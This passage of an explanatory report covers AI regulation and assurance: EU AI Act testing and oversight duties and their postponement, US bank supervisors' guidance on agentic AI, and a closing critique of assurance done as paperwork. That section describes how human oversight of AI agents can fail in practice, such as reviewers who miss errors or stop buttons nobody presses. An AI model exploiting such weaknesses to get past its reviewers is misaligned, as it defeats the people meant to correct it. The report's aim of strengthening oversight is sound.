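The EU's AI Act imposes testing and oversight duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. The current risk-management rules, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, require providers to test a system before it goes into service, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose, and to judge the remaining risk acceptable. The Act sets no error rate. The human oversight rules, on the Commission's *Article 14* page, require that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system safely.

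These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One stated reason was the delay in preparing technical standards. Most systems in service before those dates will come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

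A shop's refund workflow probably falls outside the high-risk list summarised in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law firm William Fry notes that the list may include systems that assess people's creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. It adds that if one function of a broad-purpose system is high-risk, the whole system is. If the shop also let its refund agent decide who may pay in instalments, the refund work could come under the high-risk rules too.

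American bank supervisors have been more cautious about setting rules. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced guidance dating from 2011. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance with two other agencies. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that it sets no enforceable standards and does not cover generative or agentic AI. It also excludes simple rule-based software, so a bank's refund agent and the agent's payment rule would both fall outside the guidance.

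The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, it has 16 components in six groups, one of them assurance, and creates no new requirements. Its considerations include limits on an agent's permissions, human approval of consequential decisions, tests of the controls, and records good enough to reconstruct what an agent did. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* had already reported questions from examiners about guardrails and "kill switches" in June. By October, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), supervisors were asking how banks approve and audit agents' actions.

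Regulators also have to decide how much live testing to allow. The EU AI Act permits testing in real conditions, subject to separate rules. Vietnam has created a supervised testing scheme for AI in banking, and its AI law treats AI in banking and insurance as high-risk, with compliance due in September 2027. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, has asked how its examiners can distinguish unsafe adoption from controlled experiments. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework ties the amount of oversight to the level of risk, and Tuan and Sanyal based their four autonomy levels on that principle.

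### Assurance as paperwork

Critics of assurance can point out that documents are easier to produce than safe systems. A team can choose criteria it knows it will meet, file the results and launch on the planned date. Human oversight is especially easy to document without showing that it works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily address the AI Act's demand for effective oversight. It is easier for an inspector to confirm that a stop button exists than that a tired reviewer would press it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of the Act's explicit mention of automation bias. A team can easily record that it told reviewers about this bias, but the record does not show that they catch more errors.

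The best reply is to rely on evidence that could have come out badly. Putting known wrong decisions in the review queue measures the share that reviewers catch, and a forecast written before launch can turn out wrong. The shop should also record which versions its criteria have stopped. If every version passes for two years, the team may be very good, or the criteria may be too easy.

The shop can find out which by putting a deliberately faulty version through the whole process in a test environment. For example, it could add an instruction to pay claims for damage from use, without telling the people who run the tests or approve the release. If they approve that version, the process isn't protecting customers or the shop, even if its records are complete.
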